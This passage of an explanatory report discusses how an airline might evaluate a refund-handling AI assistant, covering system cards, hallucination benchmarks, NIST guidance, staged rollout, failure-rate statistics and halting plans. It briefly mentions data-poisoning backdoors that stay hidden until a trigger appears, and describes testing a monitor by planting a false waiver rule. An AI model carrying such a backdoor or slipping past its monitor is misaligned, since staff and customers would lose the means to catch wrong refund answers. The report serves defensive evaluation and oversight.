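### What a developer's system card can add

A system card is a document in which a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic describes how it tested a model. The airline can use system cards to choose a model, but those tests don't cover the airline's policy, search tool or database.

OpenAI published a 4.2% hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra, apparently without the number of test items. This rate does not measure how often the model's answers flip. For Claude models, the published figures on rewording in Brittlebench and on unsupported citations in HalluHard come from outside researchers, not from Anthropic's system cards.

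Before relying on a rate in a system card, the airline should find out whether the rate counts claims or whole responses, how many questions it covers, whether the model could search the web and how often the model declined to answer. If a card gives no results for reworded or repeated questions, the airline should treat the model's brittleness as unmeasured.

### Dedicated tests or new scoring rules

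OpenAI would rather change how the main benchmarks score wrong answers than add another hallucination test, because developers compete on the main benchmarks.

A newer proposal, NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is meant to help organisations build their own evaluations and rely less on one-size-fits-all tests, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains. The draft was open for comment until 6 October 2026. In its four stages, an organisation sets its objectives, builds tests for its own context, takes the measurements and then questions the evidence.

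These proposals mostly solve different problems. New scoring rules could lead developers to train models that abstain more readily, which would help the airline before it bought anything. But they wouldn't show whether the assistant misreads the Saver rule, and a penalised average still hides flips that cancel out. The airline's own test covers both problems, but it doesn't affect how developers train the next model. Its second round alone took 8,250 conversations, which a small travel agency couldn't afford.

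It would be easier for benchmark developers to publish more of what they already measure. Pan and colleagues want benchmarks to report the worst results and the severity of failures as well as averages. If developers also published results for each question in several wordings, the travel agency could see how stable a model is without running thousands of conversations, though it would still have to test its own policy. Agreement on any of this may take time. NIST writes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge".

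### What testing can establish before real use

People also disagree about how much any test before release can show. A US Defense Department directive quoted by the National Academies calls for testing autonomous weapons in realistic conditions until evaluators have "sufficient confidence" that the probability and consequences of failure are as low as possible. The National Academies are more doubtful. Some attacks on a model's training data have no visible effect until the enemy shows the system a particular trigger, and their chapter calls testing every possible trigger intractable. NIST also warns that current pre-release tests of generative AI may be inadequate or may not match the conditions of use.

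Pan and colleagues take a middle position, that tests before release establish how well a system performs at first under stated conditions, and monitoring shows whether that remains true. This seems right for the airline, because its refund policy is short and it has old messages to use in tests. The test supports a claim about serious failures on ordinary refund questions, but not about failures that occur once in 10,000 conversations or about a type of ticket the airline hasn't introduced yet.

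Releasing the assistant in stages can narrow this gap. At first the assistant could draft replies that staff check before sending. With 10,000 refund conversations a month, the airline would have 30,000 checked drafts after three months. If staff found no failures and the conversations were independent, that would be enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000. But the conversations wouldn't be fully independent, since a storm that cancels 50 flights prompts hundreds of similar messages on the same day. Staff may also start approving drafts without reading them closely.

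After release, the airline has to count failures against the number of conversations. In the California data, Waymo had the most exits from autonomous mode of four companies and Zoox had far fewer, but the order reverses once the counts take distance into account:

| Company | Exits from autonomous mode | Exits per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |
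| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |

The rates don't show which cars are safer, because an exit isn't a crash and the companies may have driven on different kinds of roads. Pan and colleagues add that no public collection yet links AI agents' failures to how much people use the agents. Most of the evidence on how agents fail comes from simulated tasks, so nobody can say how far monitoring and approval steps reduce failures in real use.

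The monitor also needs to be tested. The National Academies suggest making a model fail on purpose to see whether the monitor detects the failure. The airline could add a false waiver rule to the instructions of a test copy and count how many of the resulting replies its monitor flags.

The airline should also decide in advance when to withdraw the assistant, since NIST advises organisations to have a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risks. Suppose staff review 2,000 randomly chosen refund conversations a month. At the 1% limit, they would expect to find 20 false rules. They would find 30 or more by chance in only about 2% of months, so the airline could send all refund questions back to staff if a monthly review finds that many.
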